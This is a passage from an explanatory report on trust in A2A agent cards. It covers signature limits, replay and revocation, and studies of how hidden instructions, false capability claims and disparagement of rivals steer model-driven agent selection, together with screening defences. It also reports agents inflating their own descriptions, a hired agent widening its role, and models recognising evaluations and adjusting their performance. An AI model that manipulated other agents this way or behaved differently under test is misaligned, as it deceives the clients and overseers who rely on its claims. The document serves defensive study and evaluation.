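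Providers also have to replace their keys, either on schedule or because a thief has copied one. For a planned change, Dent Check can sign its card with both the old key and the new one. Clients that know either key can check the card, and the firm removes the old signature once all clients have the new key.

Theft of a signing key is harder to handle. The specification forbids clients from using an expired or revoked key, but its instructions for checking a card don't include checking whether the provider has revoked the key. The provider can remove the key from the address where clients fetch it, but a client that has stored a copy may keep accepting it. None of the card's 14 fields records when the provider signed it or when it expires, so a client also can't tell a card that Dent Check signed last year from one that the thief signed this morning. Once the firm withdraws the key, it has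 to sign all its cards again.

The missing date also allows *replay*, in which an attacker reuses an old but genuine card. Suppose Dent Check ran its agent at an address rented from a cloud company and later gave the address up. Whoever rents it next can submit the old card to a catalogue. The signature is still valid, and clients that trust the card will send their customers' photographs to the new tenant.

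The card's version number helps only if the client has already recorded a later one. A2A also recommends ordinary web caching, where the server sets how long clients may keep a card before checking for a new one. But the signature doesn't cover the caching instructions, so whoever serves the old card can set them. The insurer's simplest protection is to fetch a fresh copy from Dent Check's own domain before sending anything sensitive.

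### What the signature supports

| Claim | Does a valid signature support it? | What else the client needs |
|---|---|---|
| The named firm published this card | Only if the client already connects the key with that firm | A list of trusted signers |
| Nobody has altered the text since signing | Yes, if the private key is still secret | A way to learn of stolen keys |
| The card is current | No | A fresh copy from the provider, or a signed expiry date |
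| The agent has the skills listed | No | Tests of the agent |
| The provider means well | No | Limits on what the agent can obtain or do |
| The agent that does the work is the one described | No | Evidence about the software and model in use |

The last row is easy to overlook because the client goes straight from reading the card to using the agent. Lin points out that a card's signature does not cover the requests that follow. Even if the claims agent reaches the right address, the provider may have changed the model behind that address since signing the card.

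The signature also gives Dent Check no information about the insurer's claims agent, because it covers only Dent Check's own card. The claims agent's login credentials identify it, but *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that the agent's request doesn't refer to the legal authority under which it acts.

Ghumare describes signing as a fix for the card's integrity, not for identity. This is more accurate than the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, which presents signed cards as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification". The client has to decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

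### Facts signed by a third party

Even if the insurer trusts the signing key, a signed card contains only what the provider has chosen to write about itself. Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for the model's origin, training or behaviour. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a document called AgentFacts, which can hold everything in an A2A card as well as statements that third parties sign as verifiable credentials. AgentFacts is part of NANDA, a planned index for finding agents across the internet.

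A client would use it as follows:

1. It looks up the agent's name in the index and gets a short signed record, which contains the address of the AgentFacts document and a limit on how long the client can keep the record.
2. It fetches the document from the agent's domain or from an independent host.
3. It checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and the issuer's list of withdrawn credentials.
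4. It applies its own rules about issuers. For example, it might accept only authorities on its list, or require at least two independent audits.
5. It connects to one of the addresses in the document.

For the insurer, the main advantage is that someone other than Dent Check can vouch for the hail estimates. An insurance trade body could sign a statement that it had audited them on a particular date. This would be worth more than the firm's own word if the insurer trusts the trade body and the audit was good.

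AgentFacts also supplies the missing date by including an expiry in every signed object. The addresses an object lists may be valid for five minutes to six hours, depending on how often the provider moves its servers. The design calls for credentials that last under five minutes and for revocation in under a second. The amount of extra data is small, since the document takes up one to three kilobytes, compared with roughly one kilobyte or less for an A2A card.

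The proposal is much less complete on who should issue these statements. Its sample document describes a Salesforce translation agent that Salesforce itself certified as "verified". The sample also includes a performance score of 4.8, without a scale. Because the format permits self-certification, an AgentFacts document can contain the same self-praise as an agent card. A client would have to check that the issuer is independent of the provider and find out what the issuer measured.

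Raskar and colleagues list revocation procedures and dispute handling as future work, so sub-second revocation is still a design target. They also haven't settled whether an agent should be able to update its own document, or what limits would prevent it from inflating its claims if it could.

A simpler option is for an auditor to add a signature to the existing A2A card. This would not invalidate the provider's signature, because the signed text leaves out the "signatures" field. But the only reason A2A gives for allowing multiple signatures is to help with changing keys, and a card has no standard place to record what an additional signer is vouching for. So the insurer would not know whether the auditor had tested the agent or merely read its card.

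### How many cards are signed

No one has measured signed cards on a large scale or published a count of how many clients check signatures. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected 310 public cards but do not report how many were signed.

The only available count of signed agent cards is very small. In *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*, Pico examined cards from a public registry and a web search on 9 May 2026. One card belonged to AgentLair, Pico's own company, which sells trust services for agents. None of the other 17 was signed, and none of their providers published a set of keys. If one public card in five were signed, a random sample of 17 would contain no signed cards only about 2 per cent of the time.

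But this sample wasn't random, and Pico excluded some cards that crashed the auditing tool. It is also somewhat unclear what the tool counted, because the post's advice on signing refers to a "card_signature" field, whereas A2A's field is "signatures". The result suggests that signing was rare on public cards that spring, but it provides little evidence about cards that business partners exchange privately.

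### Should signing be compulsory?

The best argument for making signing compulsory is that an attacker can delete an optional signature. In the worked example, the catalogue's altered card failed because the old signature was still attached. If the operator removes that signature, the claims agent receives an unsigned card, which A2A allows. A client that checks signatures only when they are present has no protection against this. If every card had to be signed, a client would have a reason to reject a card with no signature.

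Compulsory signing would also require little new software. Ghumare notes that the A2A toolkits for Python and JavaScript already include the necessary functions. The Python version raises an error if a card has no signature or an invalid one. But at present, each side has to turn its part on. In AG2, for example, signing and checking are separate options, so a provider can sign cards that no client checks. For developers who can make only one security improvement, Ghumare recommends checking signatures on the client side.

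One argument for leaving signatures optional is that some agents don't need them. If a company sets up both agents itself, or fetches a card directly from a partner's known domain, a signature adds little protection. Legitimate software also changes cards. API7.ai's gateway replaces the addresses on a card with its own, which invalidates the signatures it leaves in place. On the company's blog, Lin recommends keeping signed cards away from that part of the product. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed format with only five fields, none of them for a signature. Requiring every card to be signed would break these products until their makers redesigned them.

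Many providers also struggle with the basic format. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), an AI-generated report on the 65 public cards from Lane's search, found only ten that a client following the standard could read. The rest had errors, such as a list where the standard requires an object, or were missing from the expected address. Providers who make these mistakes would probably have trouble with canonical form and key replacement too.

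Compulsory signing would do little to prevent fraud between strangers, because a fraudster can sign a card as easily as anyone else. A client that treats any valid signature as evidence of trustworthiness would be worse off than one that treats the agent's trustworthiness as unknown.

A rule for the whole protocol seems premature while clients have no common way to connect keys with companies, but individual clients and marketplaces can be stricter now. The insurer should require a listed signer's signature on any card that reaches it through a third party, and should refuse an unsigned card from a provider that it knows signs its cards. This would stop both the catalogue's alteration and the deletion of the signature. When a stranger's card comes directly from its own domain, the insurer gains very little from a signature and has to judge the card's claims by other means.

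## How false capability claims win work

Once the claims agent has several cards for the hail job, its language model has to choose which provider's claims to rely on. The cards contain no evidence, so the model can only compare each claim with the other claims and with its own general knowledge.

Models are poor at telling a useful claim from an empty one. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) compared pairs of tool listings that differed in one respect: added praise, an added checkable specification, or which tool came first. The models gave checkable claims no more weight than praise. Praise drew them towards a tool even when the prose beside it gave a numerical limit that ruled the tool out for the job. The study tested simple tools, such as weather services, but a model reads an agent's card in much the same way. A damage-assessment agent that accepts at most ten photographs might therefore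 be chosen for a damage claim with 15, even though its provider was honest about the limit.

### Five ways a description can mislead

| Form | What the provider does | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Writes that estimates fall within 3 per cent of the repair bill when the true figure is 30 | Comparing many estimates with final bills |
| Invented skill | Lists frame damage, which its agent cannot price | A frame-damage case with a known answer |
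| Undisclosed function | Offers only estimates, but its agent also copies claimants' details for resale | Evidence from inside the provider's system |
| Disparagement of rivals | Writes that competing assessors are under investigation for fraud | A source other than the card |
| Hidden instruction | Adds text that tells the reading model to choose this agent | A careful reading of the card |

Hidden instructions are visible in the text, and attacks on rivals usually are too, but the other three may leave no trace there. A card with a false 3 per cent figure reads the same as an honest card from a better agent. The provider may not even be lying, if it measured its agent only on easy cases.

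### Which tactics work in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents bought meals or hired building contractors by dealing with the businesses' agents. A customer's agent searched a list of businesses' names and descriptions, exchanged messages with some of the businesses, received offers and paid for one. The researchers then tested five kinds of manipulative description: invented awards and certificates, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, a weak hidden instruction, and a stronger one.

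The stronger models mostly resisted the five tactics, and none had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly as resistant, although Gemini sent a restaurant an average of 1.6 out of three possible payments when it used the stronger hidden instruction. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulative business. The two small models also sent extra payments to businesses that invented awards and reviews.

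Newer models may resist such text better than these 2025 models, but this should only partly reassure the insurer, because its choice is harder than the simulated customers' was. The customers wanted particular dishes and amenities at a low price, and an agent could find out about all of these by asking. An award didn't affect whether the restaurant served the dish. The insurer wants accuracy, which it can't confirm by asking, so the provider's unsupported claim is about the quality that should decide the choice.

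The experiment also found a weakness that helps dishonest providers even when they use no manipulative text. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. In most conditions, the models hardly ever chose the third offer. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. A provider that promises anything at once therefore has an advantage over one that first checks whether it can do the job. Longer lists of candidates did not help, and customers using GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were 44 per cent worse off when searches returned 100 businesses instead of three.

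A fraudster can also copy a good provider's description. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for A2A, mixed a genuine card with ten slightly altered copies and tested whether models could identify the genuine one. They failed in 82 to 83 per cent of trials, averaged over five models. Picking at random would fail 91 per cent of the time, so reading the cards helped only a little. A signature from a provider the client already knows would solve this problem, though the signed card could still contain false claims.

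### Steering work between other agents

A dishonest description can also change how a model assesses the other candidates. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a system where one agent, the planner, used descriptions of seven workers to divide a task among them. The workers handled databases, web searches, documents, media, Python code, command-line operations and general reasoning.

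The researchers changed only the description of the database worker, which represented an agent bought from an outside provider. Its abilities stayed the same, and it did nothing harmful. They then ran the system on tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step problems that often require several kinds of tool. With accurate descriptions, the system solved 84.31 per cent of the tasks.

In the *over-assignment* test, the added text presented the command-line worker as broadly useful and reliable. The planner's use of that worker rose from 1.89 to 13.21 per cent. Of the subtasks the worker now received, 57.14 per cent fell outside its stated abilities, compared with none before. The system's success rate dropped to 72.55 per cent.

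*Exclusion* did more damage. The added text described the web worker as unreliable or unsuitable, and the planner's use of it fell from 60.38 to 3.77 per cent. The system solved only 37.25 per cent of the tasks. It also used 87 per cent less text because it skipped research that the tasks needed, so a company that monitored only its costs would have seen an improvement.

This did not require the planner to give the database worker any work. So declining to hire a suspicious agent isn't enough to protect the insurer. If the claims agent's model reads that agent's card alongside the others, the card can still bias the model against an honest assessor. The software should remove a rejected card before the model compares the rest, or have the model assess each card separately.

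Yu and colleagues repeated the exclusion test with six planner models, and use of the web worker fell to zero or close to it with all six. In a second multi-agent system, OWL, it fell from 62.75 to 24 per cent. Both systems had a central planner and a fixed group of workers, so the figures may differ for a client that searches an open catalogue.

### What providers write on public cards

These experiments show what a manipulative description can do, but not how common such descriptions are. For A2A, the best evidence of their prevalence comes from the 310 valid cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found by searching 36.1 million domains. Two people independently labelled every card without seeing the results of any automated check.

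They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious, which is roughly the difference between advertising and manipulation. After discussing these, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

The malicious card belonged to an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its description included an instruction, surrounded by ordinary marketing copy, for readers to recommend the agent first among agents of its kind. The instruction was not phrased as a command, so it looked much like the advertising around it. The description also gave an accuracy figure to a tenth of a per cent, without supporting evidence.

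One case is too few to estimate how often this happens. The labels are also based only on the cards' text. Nobody hired any of the 310 agents, so some of the 282 benign cards may describe agents that work badly or do harm, and the agent behind the malicious card may do its job well.

The team grouped attacks by purpose, drawing partly on these cards. Attacks on *selection* include instructions to the reading model, exaggerated or unsupported performance claims, and text meant to influence an automated checker. Attacks that *misrepresent capabilities* include false skills, skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose, and skills that look harmless separately but together allow something more dangerous. A third group tries to evade detection by concealing content or exploiting gaps in the checks.

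Yu and colleagues studied a much larger collection of 32,000 descriptions from three public agent marketplaces, the GPT Store, Coze and Baidu's Wenxin. They had a language model check each description for four things a planner needs to know: what the agent does, what input it accepts, what it returns and what limits apply. Most descriptions said what the agent does, but on each marketplace at least 89 per cent did not say what input it needs, and at least 94 per cent gave no limits on its use. Between 23 and 36 per cent also contained material that fitted none of the four categories, such as claims of unlimited ability or remarks addressed to the planner.

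Most of these providers were probably writing for human customers and weren't trying to deceive a model. But their descriptions make deception harder to spot, because a false claim of broad ability looks like what many honest providers write. A careful client also can't reject every card that contains praise or states no limits, because it would have few candidates left.

### Screening cards with a second model

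A client can check a card before the model that chooses ever reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a screening system, SECCARD, which works in three stages:

1. Ordinary software checks that the card has the required fields and format.
2. Fixed rules look for warning signs, such as superlatives, unsupported figures, suspicious addresses, and skills that don't match the description. Each sign adds to a score.
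3. A separate language model, the judge, reads the text and labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious. It has no tools and no memory, so an instruction that fools it cannot make it do anything except return a wrong label.

The rules rated the cryptocurrency card only as suspicious, while judges recognised it as malicious. An advantage of rules is that persuasive text can't change their verdict, but they can't take a sentence's purpose into account.

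To test the judges, the researchers took 60 benign cards from their collection and made ten altered versions of each, one for each type of attack on their list. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0 per cent of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals.

Detection rates vary widely depending on which model is the judge. On another 260 manipulative cards, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch, nine judges caught between 25.8 per cent (Mistral Nemo, a small open model) and 92.3 per cent (GPT-5.5). For exaggerated and unsupported claims, the range was 17 to 86 per cent. All nine judges had the same instructions, so a company that copies SECCARD's design but uses a cheaper model could get far less protection.

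Results on the 310 real cards were less impressive, even for GPT-5.5. The test counted the 27 suspicious cards and the malicious one as untrusted. GPT-5.5 caught 89.3 per cent of these (its *recall*) and wrongly flagged 5.0 per cent of the benign cards. Both figures sound good, but there were ten times as many benign cards as untrusted ones:

Untrusted cards flagged: 0.893 × 28 = 25

Benign cards flagged: 0.050 × 282 = 14

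Share of flagged cards that were untrusted: 25 ÷ (25 + 14) = 64.1 per cent

This last figure is the judge's *precision*. More than a third of its warnings were false alarms, and at most one of the 39 cards it flagged was outright malicious. Precision falls as untrusted cards become rarer. If only one card in 100 were untrusted and the other two rates stayed the same, the judge would flag about 89 untrusted cards and 495 benign ones in every 10,000. Only 15 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

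Other judges made a different trade-off:

| Judge | Untrusted cards caught, of 28 | Benign cards flagged, of 282 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 17.8% |

Which is best depends on what happens to a flagged card. If one of the insurer's staff reviews it, catching two more untrusted cards than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did is well worth 14 false alarms in 310 cards. If the software rejects flagged cards automatically, those 14 providers lose the work and may never find out why.

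Even a perfect judge of text would have trouble with the most common lie. Suppose that Dent Check honestly writes "within 30 per cent" and a competitor falsely writes "within 3 per cent". Whether a judge flags every unsupported figure or accepts any plausible one, it will treat both claims the same way. A dishonest provider can also run the same models itself and change its wording until the card passes. SECCARD's tests did not include attackers who adapt in this way, which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave to future work.

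### Rewriting the description

Another option is to show the choosing model only part of what the provider wrote. Warning the model seems to achieve little. In *Advertising to Agents*, a warning in the standing instructions changed the behaviour of only one model in five. The study instead recommends that catalogues put abilities and limits in structured fields, hide sales text from the model while it chooses, and list candidates in random order.

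Yu and colleagues built DescGuard, which does something similar for existing descriptions. When a provider registers an agent, DescGuard uses a language model to extract the agent's function, inputs, outputs and limits. It drops everything else, including unqualified praise, advice to the planner and remarks about other workers. A second model checks each step, and the planner never receives the original description.

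With DescGuard on, the exclusion attack largely failed. The planner's use of the web worker returned to 56.60 per cent and the success rate to 84.31 per cent, the same as with honest descriptions. With no attack, DescGuard lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points.

However, DescGuard doesn't check whether the remaining statements are true, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that false claims about ability may survive. They tested it against three of their eight attacks, but not over-assignment, the one closest to an ordinary false capability claim. In the insurer's case, DescGuard would remove a smear against Dent Check. It would probably keep the competitor's 3 per cent claim, because it is a specific statement about what the agent itself can do.

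Rewriting still looks like the better first step for a company choosing among unfamiliar providers. It stops one provider from influencing how the model evaluates another, and nobody has to decide whether a provider meant to deceive. Screening can then help a person decide which of the remaining cards need a closer look.

### How a false profile changed a payment decision

A false claim can win a task and still have no further effect, because a later agent might notice the problem and ignore the answer. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) followed false claims through to the end of the task. They wrote 975 pairs of simulated business tasks for A2A, the Agent Network Protocol and Ant Group's Bot Coordination Service. The two tasks in each pair differed only in one thing that a single participant controlled, such as its profile.

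In one pair, a supplier had asked a company to send future payments to a new bank account. The company's records showed that nobody had confirmed the request by phone or authorised it, so the old account should have stayed in use. A coordinating agent had to find a service that could provide the request's status, and a payment agent then applied a fixed rule to the answer.

1. In the honest version, one service presented itself as the supplier register and another as a desk for general correspondence. The coordinator asked the register, which reported that the change was unconfirmed and unauthorised. The payment agent kept the old account.
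2. In the dishonest version, the correspondence desk rewrote its profile to present itself as the service for account changes. The coordinator asked it instead, and it replied that the change was confirmed and authorised. The payment agent applied the same rule and marked the new account as ready for use.

The correspondence desk held the same false record in both versions, but the record did no harm in the first because nobody consulted the desk. The payment agent followed its rule both times, and the dishonest service never had to contact it, break into anything or use a false login. No real money was involved.

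This is a single illustrative case, but the wider results are similar. In one class of attacks, an agent claimed false capabilities, such as a tool or data source it did not have. Across the three protocols and three models, these attacks achieved their immediate aim in 91 to 100 per cent of completed task pairs. When they did, they changed the outcome of the task 81 to 100 per cent of the time. The newest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did only slightly better than the others on A2A.

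Other attacks, which put false content in messages on the Agent Network Protocol, were much less successful. The content nearly always reached the next agent, but it affected the outcome in only 7 to 19 per cent of those cases, because later agents looked for evidence before relying on it. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent that receives an answer may question its content but seldom asks why the coordinator chose that source.

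Liu and colleagues also tested a set of checks called the Guard on 195 pairs of finance tasks with one model. Before an agent used another's profile or answer, the Guard checked whether the evidence supported that use, and could restrict the answer or require new evidence. On A2A, the immediate success rate of false capability claims fell from 93.5 to 46.8 per cent, and the share of those successes that changed the outcome fell from 80.9 to 20.9 per cent.

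With the Guard on, no false capability claim changed an outcome on the Bot Coordination Service, but at least one task failed to finish in 23 per cent of pairs. Every task had finished without the Guard. An insurer with a backlog of hail claims might switch off a check that stopped that much work. The outcome figures also depend partly on the judgement of the same language model that the agents used, which may have made some of the same mistakes.

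### After the agent is hired

An undisclosed function is the hardest form of deception to find in advance, because everything on the agent's card can be true. Li and colleagues tested this on a system based on A2A's official sample software, with separate versions for travel, healthcare and finance. One agent's card listed only harmless abilities, but its software also had undisclosed ones. The system never detected them, and its scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

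The success rate was 100 per cent mainly because the sample software has no way to compare an agent's behaviour with its card. The lower scores are more informative because they show that one badly described agent can spoil the work of a whole group. A drop in scores might also help a company detect such an agent, but only if the company already knows how well the group performed without it.

A hired agent can also try to enlarge its role. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that such an agent could persuade each of six leading models, acting as supervisor, to involve it in tasks outside its remit.

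None of these studies hired a real outside provider and compared its work with the claims on its card, which is the biggest gap in this research. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judged only text. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the worker with the dishonest description was itself honest, and in the Microsoft market, no business had a past record that could count against it. It is therefore unknown how often providers' claims are false in practice, or how much their customers lose.

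The delay before the insurer learns the truth may matter as much as the false claim itself. The insurer can't tell a poor hail estimate from a good one until the repair shop sends its bill, perhaps weeks later. In a busy hail season, an agent with a false 3 per cent figure on its card could price repairs for hundreds of cars before the first bill arrives.

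## Testing and certifying what an agent can do

Before the repair bills arrive, the insurer may be able to find out how often an agent's estimates are correct. It can test the agent itself, rely on someone else's test, or require a deposit that the provider loses if its claim about the agent's accuracy proves false. An economic model can help work out how much a false claim must cost providers to stop them making it.

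### Agents as a market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price based on average quality, owners of good cars refuse it and leave, and the average quality falls further. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this to agents. Each agent has a true reliability *r*, the probability that it gets a given kind of task right. A client sees only the claim *a*, not *r*. On an agent card, *a* amounts to whether the provider has listed the skill, which it can do for free.

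Mittal proves that clients can't tell good providers from bad ones by claims that take no money or effort to make. If some wording made clients trust a provider more, unreliable providers would copy it, and it would soon stop being a sign of reliability. Clients therefore trust every provider as much as they would an average one.

Suppose the insurer would pay $20 per estimate to an agent it knew to be right 95 per cent of the time, and $12 to one that was right 80 per cent of the time. If it can't tell them apart and believes that half the providers are of each kind, it pays everyone $16. For 1,000 estimates in a season, the sums are:

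| | Reliable firm | Unreliable firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fees if the insurer knew the truth | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Fees if it cannot tell | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Cost of being reliable | $3,000 | $0 |
| Profit if it cannot tell | $13,000 | $16,000 |

The reliable firm would earn $3,000 more if it stopped spending on quality. Once every firm does this, the insurer expects 80 per cent from all of them and pays $12,000. That is less than the $17,000 profit a reliable firm would have made if the insurer could see quality.

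A test can change this if it is harder for unreliable providers to pass. Let *g* be the gain from passing as reliable, here $20,000 − $12,000 = $8,000. Let passing cost a reliable provider *h* and an unreliable one *h* + *c*, so that *c* is the extra cost of keeping up a false claim. Mittal proves that providers sort themselves honestly under two conditions:

*h* ≤ *g*, so that reliable providers find the test worth taking

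*c* > *g* − *h*, so that unreliable ones do not

If the test costs a reliable provider nothing, this reduces to *c* > *g*, meaning that a provider does better to be honest when sustaining an overclaim costs more than it brings in. If the test costs the reliable provider $500, the unreliable one must face an extra cost of more than $7,500.

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment on real agents. Its small simulation uses no language models, and Mittal chose the reliability values, so it can only illustrate the proof. The proof assumes that providers claim whatever pays best and that they know their own reliability, and there is now evidence on both assumptions.

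### What happened when agents wrote the claims

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a similar market from real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. Each tool had a seller's agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. Its only instruction was to get the tool chosen more often. Buyers' agents chose from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which choices would have produced an answer.

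When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions, the market collapsed much as the theory predicts. About half the data fields listed in the descriptions were missing from the sample output the sellers had seen. Sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until all the descriptions looked alike, and buyers mostly took whichever tool came first on the list. Buyers' success rate on Amazon questions fell from about 89 to 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent they would have achieved by choosing at random.

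This did not happen when four other models were the sellers. They still added claims, but mostly about fields that their tools did return, and buyers' success never ended more than seven percentage points below where it began. In 11 of these 16 markets it ended higher, because longer lists of mostly true claims helped buyers choose.

Free claims can therefore stay useful as long as the models writing them show restraint, a possibility Mittal's proof does not allow for. But the insurer doesn't know which model wrote a card or what instructions it was given. In further runs, adding a sentence asking for accuracy made the Gemini sellers much more honest, while adding one about their revenue made them less honest. Tang and colleagues suggest that marketplaces show a record of what each tool has returned next to its description.

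### Overclaiming without malice

A provider can also make a false claim because it believes its own agent. Mittal calls the result a "confident-wrong" fault, in which the agent returns a fluent, well-formed but incorrect answer with no sign of doubt. There is no error message or delay for the client's software to react to.

Two studies measured how far language models misjudge their own chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely each finished solution was to be correct. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, gave models 93 easier tasks and asked them to estimate their chances of success before starting.

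| Study | Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Fradkin and Krishnan | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Fradkin and Krishnan | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Fradkin and Krishnan | GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% |

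On the easier tasks, some models underestimated their own performance, which can be just as misleading as overestimating it. Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of these tasks, but a client comparing their predictions would always have preferred Gemini. Fradkin and Krishnan also simulated auctions in which each model's bid was based on its own predictions and had to beat a randomly drawn price. Gemini won 84.6 per cent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4 per cent.

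Newer models still overrate their own abilities. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each predicted about 70 per cent, but scored 7 and 14.5 per cent. Small models can be worse. *Blind Spots* (2026) found a gap between predicted and actual success on command-line tasks of 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A provider that uses a small model to keep its prices low may therefore also have the least accurate idea of what its agent can do. All these results come from programming and similar work, so the size of the error for hail estimates is unknown.

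An honest claim can also become false later, if the provider changes the model behind the card. Mittal calls this *drift*.

These honest mistakes are a problem for Mittal's solution. The proof assumes that each provider compares what it would lose by making a false claim with what it would gain, but a provider that sincerely believes its agent is 95 per cent reliable does not think its claim is false. A penalty can still help by giving the provider a reason to measure before it publishes. Measurement improves self-knowledge somewhat. When Fradkin and Krishnan showed models their record on other tasks, the typical gap between stated and actual success fell from about 11 to 6 percentage points. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that some models became less overconfident after experiencing failures, but others did not.

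### How errors add up along a chain

Small overestimates matter more when agents hire other agents. Suppose the damage-assessment agent identifies the damaged parts, a second agent looks up the repair method and a third prices it. Each is right 85 per cent of the time, and the estimate is right only if all three steps are. If their errors are independent, the probability of a right estimate is:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.614, or about 61 per cent

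Independence is a strong assumption, because agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs. If all three always failed on the same cars, the estimate would be right 85 per cent of the time. If no two ever failed on the same car, their failures would add up to 45 per cent and the estimate would be right 55 per cent of the time. The insurer can work out this range without knowing how the errors are related.

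If checking each step corrects half of an agent's errors, its effective reliability rises from 85 to 92.5 per cent, and the chain's rises from 61 to 79 per cent.

### Test tasks with known answers

The insurer is well placed to test a hail assessor because it has thousands of closed claims with photographs and final bills. It could proceed like this:

1. It selects closed hail claims at random and removes the customers' details.
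2. It decides what counts as right, for example an estimate within 10 per cent of the final bill.
3. It decides how many misses to allow before it sees any results.
4. It sends the photographs as ordinary jobs and counts the misses.

Mittal puts the worst-case cost of such testing at one extra task for each new pairing of provider and kind of task. This is far too low, since an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time passes a single test four times out of five. The number needed to tell 95 per cent from 80 per cent follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of misses:

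| Test tasks | Misses allowed | Chance that a 95% agent fails | Chance that an 80% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8.6% | 37.6% |
| 20 | 2 | 7.5% | 20.6% |
| 50 | 5 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Fifty tasks is the smallest number that keeps the chance of each of the two mistakes below 5 per cent, and at $20 per estimate the test costs $1,000. Telling a 95 per cent success rate from a 90 per cent one with the same confidence would take roughly 300 tasks. The result applies only to the kind of damage tested, so an agent that passes on hail damage needs a further 50-task test for bent frames.

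The main objection is that an agent may do well only when someone is testing it. A dishonest provider could send suspected tests to a better model or a human assessor. The model might also behave differently during tests without the provider's intervention. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which leading models recognised evaluations and adjusted their performance. Fifty old hail claims from a new customer in one morning would be easy to recognise as a test.

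The insurer can make this harder by mixing test cases into real work over several weeks and removing old dates from the photographs. If the agent can't tell which jobs are tests, it has to do well on all of them. But the insurer has to use the agent for real claims before it knows the result, so a human should check those estimates until the test is finished.

### Attestations from a third party

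If 40 insurers each ran 50 tests on the same agent, they would pay for 2,000 estimates to learn much the same thing. An independent tester could do it once and publish the result as an *attestation*, a signed statement that the provider can show to clients like any other credential. Mittal proposes that the tester also make its work repeatable:

1. The tester runs the agent on a public set of tasks. It records the random seed, a number that fixes any random choices in the test.
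2. It signs a transcript with the tasks, the answers, the scores and the version of the agent.
3. It publishes the transcript in a log that nobody can alter without others noticing.
4. A client checks the signature, and anyone who doubts the result can run some of the tasks again.

Clients then don't have to take the tester's word for the score, because the test can be repeated. A language model's answers vary between runs, so a repeat will rarely match exactly. But if an agent scored 95 per cent on 50 tasks and 70 per cent on the repeat, the difference would need an explanation.

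The provider probably pays the tester, which gives the tester a reason to score generously. Mittal answers that others can catch a tester who invents results, make it post a bond, and compare its scores with their own experience of the agent. A client that trusts no tester can still run its own tests. Mittal concedes that collusion can be profitable until clients have enough results of their own, and that a public log reveals invented scores but not a biased choice of tasks. For example, a colluding tester could use only easy hail cases and still get repeatable results.

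Repeatability also has a drawback, because a provider can prepare its agent for any test that is already public. Keeping the tasks secret prevents this, but then nobody else can check the tester's work. As a compromise, the tester could publish a hash of the tasks beforehand, reveal the tasks afterwards and never reuse them.

*Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) describes a verifier agent that loads the provider's model in an isolated environment, runs it on a declared set of tests and signs a report on whether the results match the provider's claims. The provider has to hand over the model itself, which a company that sells access to its agent may refuse to do.

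### Expiry dates and changed models

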